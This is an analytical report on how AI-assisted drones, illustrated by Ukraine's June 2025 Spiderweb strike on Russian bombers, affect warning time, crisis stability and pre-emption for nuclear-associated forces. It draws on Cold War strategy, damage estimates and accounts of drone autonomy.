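# AI-enabled drones and surprise strikes on nuclear-associated forces: effects on warning time and pre-emption

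## Nuclear forces, warning and the first-strike problem

A surprise strike on nuclear-associated forces is an attack on what a state uses to deliver or control nuclear weapons or to warn of a nuclear attack: bombers, missiles, submarines, bases, radars and command systems, including those that also serve in conventional war. In June 2025 Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, wrecked a number of Russian bombers with small drones launched from trucks inside Russia. Strategists had long assumed that only a nuclear-armed attacker could seriously harm such forces. Since the strike, analysts have argued over whether attacks of this kind, helped by software that does more of the steering, leave nuclear states with less warning and more reason to strike first. American analysts asked much the same question about Soviet bombers and missiles in the 1950s, and most of the vocabulary comes from their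 work.

### The three legs

The United States and Russia each deploy long-range nuclear weapons on land-based intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched ballistic missiles and heavy bombers, which strategists call the three legs of a triad. The American triad dates from the early 1960s. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), it arose partly because each military service wanted a share of the arsenal, and the Pentagon only later accepted the argument that the strengths of one leg make up for the weaknesses of another.

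The legs differ in how they might survive an attack. The United States keeps 400 Minuteman III missiles in silos across Wyoming, Montana and North Dakota, and an attacker would have to hit the silos more or less one by one with powerful, accurate weapons. Russia also puts missiles on road vehicles, which can leave their garrisons. Submarines depend on staying hidden. The US Navy has 14 that carry ballistic missiles, and official American policy has for years described them as the most survivable leg. In the last detailed count under the New START treaty, in September 2022, they carried 981 of the 1,420 deployed American warheads, compared with 396 on land-based missiles and 43 on bombers. The treaty counted one warhead per bomber, although each could carry up to 20.

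Bombers on the ground are the most exposed nuclear forces, for reasons that missile analyst Fabian Hoffmann set out just after the June 2025 attack in Missile Matters' *Did Ukraine Undermine Russia's Strategic Deterrent?*. Bombers are slow to get away unless their crews are already on alert. They can need hours to reach a target, and air defences may stop them on the way. They are also "soft", meaning a modest explosion will ruin one, and they are based at only a handful of airfields. American bombers are more concentrated than Russian ones. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Strategic Bombers* (2026) places all 20 B-2s at one base in Missouri and all 76 B-52s at two others.

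States keep bombers partly because people can see them. A government can fly bombers to an ally's airfield during a crisis as a signal, which it cannot do with a submerged submarine. Bombers can also turn back, so a commander can send them off on a doubtful warning with orders to return unless told to continue, whereas nobody can reliably recall a missile. But the bombers have to take off before the attack lands, and Russia does not seem to count on that. Hoffmann puts its bombers at about 10 per cent of its deployed strategic launchers and thinks Moscow does not expect them to survive a full-scale nuclear war. The Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM) likewise judges that Russia's ability to retaliate rests mainly on its submarines and land-based missiles. *Untangling Operation Spiderweb* (2025), an account of the attack by the Russian news outlet Meduza, describes the bombers'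 main use as demonstrating power and readiness to act.

### Equipment with two jobs

Many of these aircraft are dual-capable, meaning they can carry out both nuclear and conventional missions. Russia does not divide its bomber fleet between the two. The crews that fire conventional Kh-101 cruise missiles at Ukraine also train to fire the nuclear Kh-102, and the only difference is which missile the ground crew loads. The United States has partly separated the two roles. It converted its B-1B bombers to conventional missions in the 1990s, and a 2022 State Department count listed only 46 B-52s as able to carry nuclear weapons. Even so, every American bomber that can carry nuclear weapons can also carry conventional ones.

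Radars, satellites and bases can also serve both nuclear and conventional purposes, a mixing that Acton, Li and Zhao (2018) call "entanglement". *Reducing the Risks From Nuclear Entanglement* gives examples from three countries. American early-warning satellites and radars would detect a nuclear strike, but they also cue defences against conventional ballistic missiles. Russian warning radars also track objects in space. Some Chinese missile bases are responsible for both nuclear and non-nuclear brigades. An enemy may therefore have a sound conventional reason to destroy something that the owner also needs for nuclear war, and the owner may mistake the attack for the start of an attempt to disarm it. Few officials in China or Russia regard accidental escalation as a serious risk, according to the paper. Acton, Li and Zhao think this confidence makes such escalation more likely, because leaders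 who dismiss the danger do little about it in peacetime.

### Wohlstetter and the bombers on the runway

The original worry about surprise concerned airfields. In 1951 the US Air Force asked RAND, a research organisation that worked largely for it, to study where to base its bombers. In the resulting report, completed in 1954, Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues concluded that the overseas bases planned for the bombers were too vulnerable. Flying every mission from the United States with aerial refuelling would have been safer, but so expensive that the force would have shrunk drastically. They preferred to keep the bombers at home and use foreign airfields for brief refuelling stops, and the Air Force pulled many of its aircraft back.

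Albert Wohlstetter, the study's lead author, later turned the finding into a general argument. *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958) argued that deterrence depends on the force that survives an enemy attack. Most commentators of the day believed instead that two countries with hydrogen bombs deterred each other more or less automatically. One obsolete bomber with one old atomic bomb might destroy a great many modern jets on the ground, so a state could be ahead in every category of weapon and still be unable to retaliate. Strategists now use the term second-strike capability for the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. A missile submarine provides this capability if it is at sea when its home port is destroyed and can still receive orders and fire.

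The clause about orders matters. Wohlstetter listed six hurdles for any retaliatory force. It has to:

- run safely and affordably in peacetime;
- survive the attack;
- receive a decision to retaliate;
- reach enemy territory with enough fuel;
- get past the air defences;
- destroy targets that the enemy may have sheltered.

A force that fails to meet any one of these requirements does not deter. Submarines are good at surviving but less good at receiving orders. Bombers in the 1950s were vulnerable to attack, and Wohlstetter rejected the popular belief that a third of them were always in the air. According to the public record, each aircraft flew about 31 hours a month, or 4 per cent of the time, often without bombs. He also did not think that spreading the aircraft over more airfields would be enough by itself. A missile costing perhaps $16 million could destroy a squadron that cost half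 a billion dollars over five years. Even after he allowed for missiles that failed or missed, the cost ratio favoured the attacker by at least ten to one.

A counterforce attack targets an opponent's weapons and command systems rather than its cities. RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956) works through many hypothetical ones. In one, set in 1961, about 500 Soviet bombers attacked the airfields of Strategic Air Command, the American bomber force. They took the most obvious route, over the Arctic and across a line of radars in the far north, which gave the defenders an average of more than four hours before the bombs fell. About 120 bombers got through. Only 12 per cent of the American aircraft took off ready to fight. Most of the rest survived the first wave but lacked the crews, fuel or weapons to go to war. Four hours was a generous estimate, because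 the new Soviet bombers would have the range to fly round the end of the radar line and arrive from the south.

Warning matters so much here because a bomber force, unlike a city, can leave before the attack arrives. The RAND analysts distinguished between strategic and tactical warning. Strategic warning is intelligence, days to months ahead, that an attack is being prepared, such as reports of Soviet bombers gathering at forward airfields. Tactical warning is detection that an attack has begun, before the weapons arrive, as when the northern radars picked up the 500 bombers. The analysts distrusted strategic warning because preparations for an attack look much like exercises, and an enemy can hold exercises to cause confusion. Intelligence is likely to show, at most, that an attack may be coming. No government could start a nuclear war on that basis. It could put more crews on alert, but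 alerts wear out people and aircraft, and a government that raises too many will start to discount them.

### Schelling and the fear of being second

Vulnerable forces that threaten an enemy also endanger their owner, because they give the enemy a reason to strike first. RAND's early paper *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* called a vulnerable bomber force "an urgent invitation". The 1956 analysts explained that if the United States had a large bomber force it could not protect, the Soviet Union would win a war by striking first and lose by waiting. Waiting would therefore look reckless even to Soviet leaders who did not want to fight.

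Thomas Schelling, an economist who also wrote for RAND, asked what happens when both sides can reason this way, first in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958) and again in a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980 edition). He gave the example of a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot, and the burglar would be glad to leave. But each may suspect that the other is about to fire, and each knows that the other may suspect the same of him. Each man's fear gives the other more reason to be afraid, and one may fire even though both would rather have walked away. Schelling treated this spiral as an intuition that needed testing, and his models did not simply confirm that it would lead two rational governments to war.

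Schelling's remedy is to protect each side's ability to retaliate. Two gunfighters in a Western are on edge because whoever draws first lives. If both were sure of living long enough to shoot back accurately, neither would gain by drawing first, and neither would have much reason to fear that the other might. Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side in a crisis gains by striking first. Two states that both keep well-hidden missile submarines at sea come close to it. Schelling accepted the odd consequence that measures against surprise attack should protect weapons before people, because safe weapons remove the motive to strike first. A country can therefore be better off when its rival's retaliatory force is safe.

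Pre-emption means striking first because one believes the opponent is about to strike, though people often use the word for any attack that comes first. The standard example is Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967. A preventive attack is meant to stop a threat expected later, with no attack believed imminent, as when Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. Schelling's burglar problem concerns pre-emption, where the decision to strike depends mainly on warning. The decision to attack preventively depends more on how a government expects the balance of strength to shift over the years. The political scientist Dan Reiter, cited in a Carnegie Council essay, found only three pre-emptive wars in a century: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea and the 1967 war. Three cases cannot settle much about nuclear crises, but they suggest that the fear of being struck first seldom starts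 a war by itself.

### Drones launched from inside the country

"AI-enabled drone" is a loose term that covers aircraft with very different degrees of autonomy. Some are remotely piloted and have software that might steady the flight or hold a course if the radio link drops, while a person does everything else. Many first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers through an onboard camera and often crashes into the target, are of this kind. With other drones, the pilot picks out a target on the screen and the software takes over terminal guidance, the steering in the last seconds or minutes of flight. The most autonomous drones have automatic target recognition, software that identifies a type of target in sensor images. They can fly to an area, find a matching object and attack it without a person choosing that particular object. Press accounts often leave unclear which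 kind of drone an attacker used.

Where a drone is launched may matter more than how intelligent it is. When a country fires a long-range missile, satellites can detect the heat of the launch, radars can follow the warhead, and its track shows which country fired it. An intercontinental missile takes roughly half an hour to arrive, and the nuclear powers have built their alert procedures around that interval. A drone launched from a lorry a few kilometres from an airfield never crosses the frontier those sensors monitor. Wohlstetter remarked that the difficulty of coordinating a bomber raid depends more on how long the aircraft spend inside the defender's warning net than on how far they travel. For a drone launched nearby, that time may be close to zero. The 1956 analysts had also hoped to force an attacker to send larger raids, which radars would detect, but small drones launched inside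 the country avoid that problem too. Strategic warning also changes, because the preparations look like freight and rented sheds, so detecting them falls more to police and counter-intelligence than to satellites.

Small drones are far less destructive than the bombers feared in the 1950s. The Soviet bomb in RAND's scenario would have wrecked unprotected aircraft more than four nautical miles away, so a few bombers getting through could have destroyed a base. A small drone carries a small conventional charge. It has to reach each aircraft separately, and it cannot harm a submarine on patrol. But this limited power may make an attacker more willing to use drones. Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, raise the possibility that an attacker using no nuclear weapons will expect the victim to hesitate before responding with them, even after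 a serious loss to its nuclear forces.

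## How Ukraine struck Russian bombers from trucks in June 2025

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's domestic security agency, the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU), launched small drones from trucks parked near Russian air bases and flew them into bombers standing in the open. The farthest base they reached was about 4,300 kilometres from Ukraine. The SBU named the operation Spiderweb. Much of what analysts now say about drones and nuclear forces is based on this one operation, and accounts of it still disagree on basic points, including how many aircraft Russia lost.

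### A year and a half of preparation

Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, said in *A Brilliant Operation Was Carried Out on Enemy Territory* (2025) that he had authorised the attack a year and six months earlier. He later said the planning took a year, six months and nine days, which puts its start in late November 2023. Vasyl Maliuk, who headed the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU), outlined the logistics in the agency's *SSU carries out historic special operation in russia's rear*. His agents took the drones into Russia first, and then mobile wooden cabins. They bribed Russian customs officers to get the cabins through, according to Ukrainian News' *We neutralize 34% of RF's strategic aviation*.

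Inside Russia, the agents hid the drones under the cabins' roofs and put the cabins on trucks. Flatbed trucks routinely carry similar sheds around the country. The SBU published photographs of the work in a warehouse that turned out to be in Chelyabinsk, an industrial city near the Urals. Russian authorities suspect a 37-year-old Ukrainian who had moved there, opened a freight business in October 2024 and acquired several trucks that December. If they are right, the last six months of preparation looked to outsiders like the ordinary business of a new, small haulage firm.

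The drivers apparently did not know what they were carrying. They gave similar accounts of being hired to deliver cabins and then told by phone where to stop. Russia charged four of them with terrorism, and in September 2026 a Moscow court released them for lack of evidence. Zelenskyy said that the people who assisted the operation had left Russia before it began, and that their "office" had been next door to a regional headquarters of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service.

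Once the trucks were in position, the cabin roofs opened by remote control and the drones flew out. One truck had stopped about seven kilometres from its target. Zelenskyy said that 117 drones were used, with the same number of operators. The operators worked from Ukraine and, in most published accounts, watched the drones' video and sent commands over Russia's own mobile phone networks. Connections over that distance lag and sometimes drop, and the SBU said that onboard software took control of some drones that lost the signal. At one launch site, onlookers attacked the drones with stones and small arms, apparently the only direct resistance at that site.

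Pavel Podvig, director of the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, told Meduza that the attackers probably needed no special intelligence from the United States, since someone on a hill with binoculars could have confirmed that the bombers were there. The United States says Ukraine gave it no notice. If Podvig is right, the hard parts were being patient and having people inside Russia, and many states could manage both without spy satellites.

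### Two bases out of five

The attack destroyed bombers at two of the five bases. At Belaya in Siberia, satellite images from 4 June showed the remains of three Tu-95MS and four Tu-22M3 bombers. The Tu-95MS is a large propeller-driven aircraft that carries long-range cruise missiles, and the Tu-22M3 is a supersonic bomber with a shorter range. At Olenya in the far north, burn marks on the tarmac matched the loss of five aircraft, at least three of them Tu-95MSs and one probably an An-12 transport. These identifications come from *Confirmed Losses Of Russian Aircraft Mount After Ukrainian Drone Assault* (2025), published by the American defence news site TWZ. Some of the Tu-95MSs already had conventional cruise missiles under their wings.

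The results elsewhere were much poorer:

- **Dyagilevo**, in the Ryazan region, is a training centre for the bomber force. Three Tu-95MSs and five Tu-22M3s were there, and an image from the next day showed no obvious damage to any aircraft. By one account the drones burned only grass. TWZ cautions that shrapnel can put holes in an aircraft that a satellite will not pick up.
- **Ivanovo** is the home base of the A-50, a radar plane of which Russia had about nine before the full-scale war. Ukrainian video shows drones landing on the radar domes of two of them. Both domes were badly weathered and at least one aircraft lacked engines, so neither may have been in service.
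- **Ukrainka**, in the Amur region near China, was the most distant target. The truck carrying the drones caught fire on the way and exploded, killing its driver. Claims circulated online that the attack had hit a Tu-95MS at the base anyway, but TWZ found the pictures inconclusive.

Ukraine's official accounts list four airfields and omit a fifth, Ukrainka, in the Amur region. Russia's defence ministry acknowledged attacks on all five. It said that it had repelled those in the Ivanovo, Ryazan and Amur regions, and admitted only that several aircraft had caught fire at the other two bases. Satellite images are broadly consistent with the ministry's account of where bombers burned, although the attack in Amur seems to have failed because a truck caught fire.

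Not all five strikes worked, so an attacker who needed every one to succeed would have failed. Any loss of bombers helped Ukraine, which wanted fewer of them firing missiles at its cities.

The SBU also said it had hit Tu-160s, the newest and largest Russian bombers. Liang (2025) reports in *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks*, an Arms Control Association article, that no image or video shows that it destroyed one. Podvig interpreted the apparent absence of Tu-160s from the target list as restraint, because Ukraine seemed to have targeted bombers used to attack it, and Russia had reportedly not been using Tu-160s that way. His interpretation fits what happened at Belaya, where open-source analysts had counted seven Tu-160s the day before the strike, within reach of the drones that destroyed seven other bombers. The truck on its way to Ukrainka fits it less well, and Podvig acknowledged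 that Ukraine may have tried to strike more bases than it did.

### Counting the aircraft

Estimates of the damage range from about ten aircraft destroyed to 41 hit. Much of the gap comes from counting aircraft that were hit but not destroyed. A drone can hit a bomber and fail to explode, or cause only repairable damage.

The figure of 41 aircraft "hit" comes from the SBU itself. Two Ukrainian open-source groups examined the video it released. DeepState found attacks on 25 aircraft and CyberBoroshno on 22 or 23, according to The Insider's *Caught in the “Spiderweb* (2025). The footage therefore supports a little over half the claim. Ukrainian officials have also described the 41 in different ways. Zelenskyy said three days after the attack that half were beyond repair. In August 2025 Maliuk cited partners' data that between 13 and 21 were irretrievable. By the first anniversary, the SBU's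 *June 1, 2025* stated that all 41 "were destroyed". Nothing published in between supports the claim that all 41 were destroyed. On 3 June 2025, Ukraine's General Staff had added 12 aircraft to its daily tally of Russian losses without explanation, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russia lost 12 aircraft, Ukraine's military claims days after drone strike* (2025).

Western officials gave figures but not the evidence behind them. Reuters' *US suggests Kyiv drone ops hit fewer Russian planes than claimed* (2025) cites two anonymous US officials who put the number of aircraft hit at about half of Ukraine's total. Meduza's *Ukraine’s ‘Spiderweb’ operation damaged 40 Russian aircraft, destroying at least 10–13* (2025) quotes a senior NATO official whose total of 40 was much closer to Ukraine's. The official identified only 28 of the 40 by type (15 Tu-95s, 12 Tu-22M3s and one A-50).

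Janes, a defence intelligence company, used the most transparent method. It identified the parked aircraft shown in the strike videos and looked for them in satellite images from before and after the attack. It classed seven Tu-95MSs, four Tu-22M3s and one An-12 as destroyed, two more bombers as damaged and eight other aircraft as possibly damaged. Others have since repeated the total of 22 without these qualifications. Missile Matters, for example, described all 22 as heavily damaged or destroyed.

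| Source | Destroyed | Hit or damaged, including destroyed | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Service of Ukraine | no figure at first | 41 | its own count |
| Ukraine's General Staff, in The Kyiv Independent | 12 | no figure | daily tally, no details |
| US officials, in Reuters | about 10 | up to 20 | unpublished assessment |
| NATO official, in Meduza | at least 10 to 13 | 40 | unpublished intelligence |
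| Janes | 12 | 14, and possibly 8 more | strike video matched to satellite images |
| TWZ | 10 or 11 bombers | no figure | satellite images and video, base by base |

Satellite counts also contain errors. Cloud covered some bases for days, and although radar satellites can see through cloud, their images were too coarse to settle whether an aircraft was destroyed. Russian crews also cleared wreckage and moved aircraft, so later images were less useful than early ones. Some observers overestimated the damage because they mistook car tyres, which Russia lays on its bombers to confuse image-matching weapons, for scorch marks. Analysts working from much the same images could differ by a few aircraft. The group AviVector counted 15 destroyed, according to The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb*.

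The best-supported estimate is that the strike destroyed about a dozen aircraft, 11 of them bombers. Janes and TWZ reached this figure from images, and the US and NATO estimates and the Ukrainian General Staff's tally are close to it. *Russia Faces Struggle to Replace Bombers Lost in Ukrainian Drone Strikes* (The Moscow Times, 2025) reports that Russian military bloggers, who had no reason to exaggerate Ukraine's success, also estimated that about a dozen planes were seriously damaged. The number of damaged but repairable aircraft is much less certain, and outside observers may never be able to establish it.

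### Why 34 per cent and 20 per cent can describe the same attack

Maliuk said the drones hit 34 per cent of the strategic cruise-missile carriers "at the main russian airfields". The Financial Times published a figure of about 20 per cent, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) repeated, for the share of Russia's "operationally ready" long-range aviation. The two percentages are based on different loss counts and different fleets.

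If the SBU calculated its 34 per cent by dividing its 41 aircraft by the total, that total was about 120, roughly the whole bomber fleet. *Ukraine conflict*, a Janes report by Jennings, gives a pre-attack count of 129: 16 Tu-160s, 55 Tu-95MSs and 58 Tu-22M3s. But the 41 cannot all be missile carriers. The types listed in the Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU will strike the enemy where they consider themselves unreachable* include A-50 radar planes, An-12 transports and Il-78 tankers, none of which launches cruise missiles. So the service either calculated the percentage in some other way or counted aircraft that are not missile carriers.

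The 20 per cent figure excludes the many Russian bombers that were in maintenance or too worn to use. The Insider judged that 12 to 14 bombers were out of action at least temporarily, which it put at up to 15 per cent of the known fleet but about 20 per cent of the Tu-95MSs and Tu-22M3s fit for combat. The drones mostly struck usable aircraft. Some were fuelled when they burned, and Hoffmann inferred in Missile Matters that Russia had probably meant to fly them within a day.

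By a stricter count, the attack destroyed 11 of the 129 bombers in the Janes total, or under 9 per cent. The New START treaty counted only the Tu-95MS and the Tu-160 as heavy bombers, and Russia lost seven of those 71, or about 10 per cent. The share of usable aircraft lost was the relevant measure for Ukraine, which wanted fewer missiles fired at it in the near term. The 10 per cent figure is probably the better starting point for assessing the effect on Russia's nuclear forces.

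### Cheap drones and bombers that Russia cannot replace

The Insider puts the price of each drone at under $1,000, and other reports put it at about $2,000. Even at the higher price, all 117 drones would have cost less than $250,000. The SBU valued the Russian aircraft at more than $7 billion, which would be about 30,000 times the cost of the drones.

That ratio overstates the attacker's advantage. The $7 billion covers all 41 aircraft; if it is spread evenly, the 12 destroyed account for about $2 billion. The price of the drones also leaves out the trucks, the warehouse, the bribes and a year and a half of many people's work. Ukraine has not published those costs. Even if they brought the total to a hundred times the price of the drones, the ratio for the destroyed aircraft would still be nearly ninety to one, compared with the ten to one that alarmed Wohlstetter in 1958.

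Money is a poor measure of these losses because Russia cannot buy replacements. It has built no Tu-95 since 1992, and the Tu-22M3 has been out of production for decades. The only strategic bomber it still makes is the Tu-160, at a rate of one a year according to the Carnegie Endowment, so replacing the lost aircraft would take at least seven years. It may take longer, since the current Tu-160 line uses parts left over from Soviet times. William Alberque, a former NATO arms control official, told the Financial Times that replacement could take years or even decades and that Moscow might not try, according to Charter 97's *Russia Will Never Rebuild Its Strategic Bomber Fleet After The Spider Web*.

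Russian air attacks on Ukraine did not decrease after the bombers were lost. Russia launched about 90 drones and missiles a day in January 2025 and about 140 a day in August. At least 95 per cent of them were drones, which do not need bombers to launch them. But The Insider found that the remaining Tu-95MSs and Tu-160s were also flying combat missions far more often than before.

### Where the bombers went

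By the end of the summer, Russia had moved most of its remaining bombers to the Far East and was flying them from there. The Tu-95MSs went mainly to Ukrainka, some 8,000 kilometres from the war. Ukrainka had been the only target in the June operation whose drone truck burned. Tu-160s from Belaya went even farther, to Anadyr and Yelizovo near the Pacific.

The relocated bombers still had to fly to Olenya, or to Engels-2 on the Volga, for servicing and weapons, and the launch areas for missiles aimed at Ukraine did not change. The Insider estimated that a Tu-95MS mission from Ukrainka took around 23 hours in the air, compared with four or five before the move. The aircraft's engines reportedly have a limit of 200 flight hours a year, which eight or nine such missions would use up. At an old estimate of $20,000 per flight hour for the Tu-160, a sortie's cost rose from at most $100,000 to nearly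 $500,000.

The Insider says plainly that Spiderweb caused the move. Frank Ledwidge, a former intelligence analyst, was more cautious in the week after the attack, noting that the first transfers could have been a planned rotation or a routine security measure. Bombers already changed bases often before June, largely to escape Ukrainian attacks, according to TWZ's *What Ukraine's Unprecedented Drone Attack Means For Russian Bomber Force*, and many of the Tu-95MSs at Olenya may have arrived there only recently.

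A rotation does not easily explain why Russia accepted 23-hour missions for months. Russia must have wanted, at least in part, to protect the aircraft, but it is harder to tell from which threat. A distance of 8,000 kilometres protects bombers well against drones flown from Ukraine but poorly against drones launched from a truck, and a truck had already set out for Ukrainka. The move would make sense as a response to Ukraine's growing fleet of long-range drones even if Spiderweb had never happened, and the two motives may be impossible to separate.

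The transfers went on through 2026. On 11 September AviVector counted 39 Tu-95MSs and 11 Tu-160Ms at Ukrainka in a satellite image. Five of the Tu-95MSs had arrived from Olenya two days earlier. Antena 3's *De ceva vreme, Ucraina distruge „discret” flota de bombardiere strategice ale Rusiei* (2026), a Romanian report, reproduced the count. The total of 50 bombers was about the same as AviVector's count at Belaya the day before Spiderweb. In November, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Strikes Put Russia’s Strategic Bomber Fleet on the Run*, Ukrainian Air Force spokesman Yurii Ihnat said that Russia was again moving bombers to save them from attack. He added that they could be back in European Russia within half a day.

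### Later strikes on parked aircraft

Ukraine went on attacking parked aircraft, but the confirmed bomber losses of 2026 came from drones that flew the whole way from Ukraine.

Both of those losses were Tu-95s at Engels-2. In July 2026 the Security Service of Ukraine claimed in *Tankers, strategic bomber, oil depots and military facilities* (2026) that its drones had flown about 800 kilometres and cut the tail off a Tu-95MS. Satellite images support the claim about the damage, though reports differ on whether the strike was on 16 or 19 July. On 28 August another strike took off much of a second Tu-95's right wing, as satellite images also show. The Telegraph's investigation of the two attacks, summarised in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Knocks Out Two of Russia’s Irreplaceable Tu-95 Strategic Bombers*, cites analysts who doubt that either aircraft will fly again. The drones had an estimated range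 of 2,000 kilometres, so they could fly around the densest air defences. Justin Bronk of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, said that Russia could no longer defend any one site as heavily as it used to, even one as important as Engels. The aircraft hit in August was reportedly a trainer, and if so, its loss mattered less to the missile campaign.

Other reports are weaker evidence of bomber losses. *Ukrainian Drone Strikes On Parked Russian Aircraft Seen In "Greatest Hits" Video* (Newdick, 2026) reports the SBU's January 2026 claim that its drones struck at least 15 aircraft on airfields during 2025. The figure is too low to include the 41 the SBU claims for Spiderweb, and it counts aircraft struck, not bombers destroyed. Euromaidan Press (2026) attributes the 2026 crash of a Tu-22M3 to apparent engine failure, so that aircraft should not be counted as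 a loss to Ukrainian strikes.

The number of Tu-95s left is uncertain. Subtracting the seven lost in Spiderweb and the two at Engels from the earlier Janes total of 55 leaves about 46. Oryx, a project that logs equipment losses from open sources, had counted at least 11 destroyed during the war before it added the Engels pair. RUSI's Robert Tollast thinks only 20 to 30 may be in service, perhaps fewer, according to RMF24's *Drony SBU zmorą Kremla. Ukraina uderza w rosyjską triadę nuklearną*, a Polish report on the Telegraph's findings. But AviVector saw 39 at Ukrainka alone that month. Tollast and AviVector could both be right if a third or more of the aircraft on the tarmac cannot fly missions.

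In the most recent large claim, on 25 November 2026, Ukraine's General Staff said it had hit three MiG-31s, which launch Kinzhal ballistic missiles at Ukraine, and two Su-34 fighter-bombers at Savasleyka, an air base east of Moscow about 420 miles from the border. None of these aircraft are strategic bombers. The General Staff said only that the five would not fly "for some time", and Russia did not immediately comment. Ukraine did not name the weapon. *Map Shows Long Range Ukraine Strike That Damaged Five Jets* (Cole, 2026) reports that Russian bloggers guessed at Neptune missiles or jet-powered drones. Ukraine would ordinarily launch either from its own side of the border.

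## What AI adds to drone guidance and targeting

How easily a defender can stop a drone depends on which tasks software has taken over from people, so it helps to examine each task in an attack separately. The fullest public account is *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published in March 2025 after dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and drone makers.

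| Task | What people do | What software does | What changes if software takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Pick the base and the aircraft | Sorts images, messages and intercepts | Fewer analysts can watch more places |
| Planning routes | Plot a path around air defences | Stores the path | Planners can revise a route faster |
| Navigating | Watch and correct | Holds course, sometimes by matching the ground to stored images | The drone can do without satellite navigation |
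| Recognising the target | Look at the video | Marks likely targets | The drone can find a target after losing its pilot |
| Steering at the end | Fly by hand, or select the target and let go | Keeps the target in view and flies to it | Jamming near the target matters less, and so does skill |
| Coordinating several drones | Assign a pilot to each | Little, outside experiments | One person could direct many drones |

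People still choose the targets. An operator of the Lyutyi, a long-range drone that Ukraine has used heavily against Russian oil refineries, told CSIS that each mission comes with a plan of 15 to 20 pages, written by analysts he does not know. Software helps such analysts sift their material. A Ukrainian system called Griselda transcribes and sorts intercepted Russian conversations, and its founder, who has a commercial interest in it, estimates that it saves 99 per cent of the human labour. The saving matters less for strikes on bombers than it might for other targets, because bombers stand in the open at a few well-known airfields.

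Software does more of the navigating. An industry representative told CSIS that some long-range drones work out their position without satellite navigation by comparing their camera view with satellite and terrain data stored on board. Errors are still possible over long distances. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, a Ukrainian news report from September 2026, an expert warns that a drone flying 200 kilometres by itself could go wrong on the way and endanger friendly troops or civilians. A drone launched from a truck seven kilometres from its target has little distance in which to drift off course. Advanced navigation software therefore adds less to an attack like Spiderweb than to the long flights that reached Engels-2 in 2026.

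### How software recognises an aircraft, and how it fails

Automatic target recognition software scans the camera image for anything of interest, classifies what it finds, and tracks the object from frame to frame. Developers train a neural network on many labelled pictures until it labels new ones correctly. In flight, a small computer on the drone scores how closely each object in view resembles what the network has learned. If the score is high enough, the pilot sees a box around the object, or a more autonomous drone treats it as the target.

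Ukrainian firms mostly train small networks on small sets of images, because these networks can run on cheap chips and engineers can retrain them quickly. CSIS found that recognition ranges had grown from 300 metres to an average of about one kilometre in combat and up to two kilometres in ideal conditions.

Oleksii Hetman, a military analyst, told UNN that such software compares camera images with stored examples and does not understand the situation as an operator would. Most of its failures follow from this. A network trained only on images of aircraft taken from the ground may give a low score to the same aircraft seen from above, where the wings fill the picture. One trained on images of a few museum aircraft in good light may have learned to use the museum's lawn as a cue for identifying aircraft. A cover, a net or the car tyres that Russia lays on its bombers can break up an aircraft's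 outline. Developers can lower the score at which the software accepts a match, but then it will also accept more things that are not aircraft.

Decoys exploit the same weakness, since recognition software should give a convincing dummy a high score. CSIS lists inflatable tanks and false artillery among the main obstacles to automatic recognition, but it also credits AI with spotting decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye. Both can be true for a while, because engineers retrain their networks on recent footage, the enemy changes the decoys, and whoever adapted last has the advantage. Fog, rain, snow and darkness are harder to overcome because they degrade the images from ordinary and infrared cameras. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, judged in June 2025 that drones with machine learning still needed an operator to identify targets, and people to retrain the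 software for unfamiliar surroundings.

Bombers should be easier to recognise than most targets because they are very large, stationary and of only a few types. But for the same reasons, an attacker has less need of recognition software to find them. The software is much more useful against a truck that may have moved since anyone last saw it.

### Letting go of the stick

The AI function that Ukrainian forces use most is terminal guidance. It is more modest than automatic recognition because a person still picks the target. NPR reporters watched a test pilot fly an unarmed drone towards a car on a dirt road, lock on to it and let go of the control stick (*How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*, 2026). The drone then flew itself to the moving car. Its maker, The Fourth Law, says that the software guides the drone over the last 500 metres.

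That was a manufacturer's demonstration, but NPR reports that dozens of Ukrainian units now use the drone. According to *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026), AI terminal guidance reached short-range FPV drones on a large scale in 2025 and the larger "middle strike" drones, which attack supply lines well behind the front, in 2026. In 2024, by contrast, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, equal to about half of one per cent of the nearly two million drones it built that year.

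People cite estimates of how much autonomous navigation improves the hit rate more confidently than the evidence warrants. The best-known figures come from CSIS, which reports, based on interviews rather than a trial, that it raises the success rate of drone strikes from around 10 to 20 per cent to around 70 to 80 per cent. CSIS describes the gain as three to four times, although its percentages imply between three and a half and eight. The gain also depends heavily on the pilot. Elsewhere CSIS puts the success rate of highly skilled operators at 30 to 50 per cent without such help, so the same software would less than triple their rate.

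Another reason for caution about the higher figure is that it may partly reflect what the industry already expected. In 2024 a Ukrainian official told Reuters that most FPV units hit their targets 30 to 50 per cent of the time, and new pilots as little as 10 per cent. The official predicted about 80 per cent with AI, a prediction carried by the Christian Science Monitor. The people CSIS interviewed some months later may have measured 70 to 80 per cent, or may partly have been repeating that expectation.

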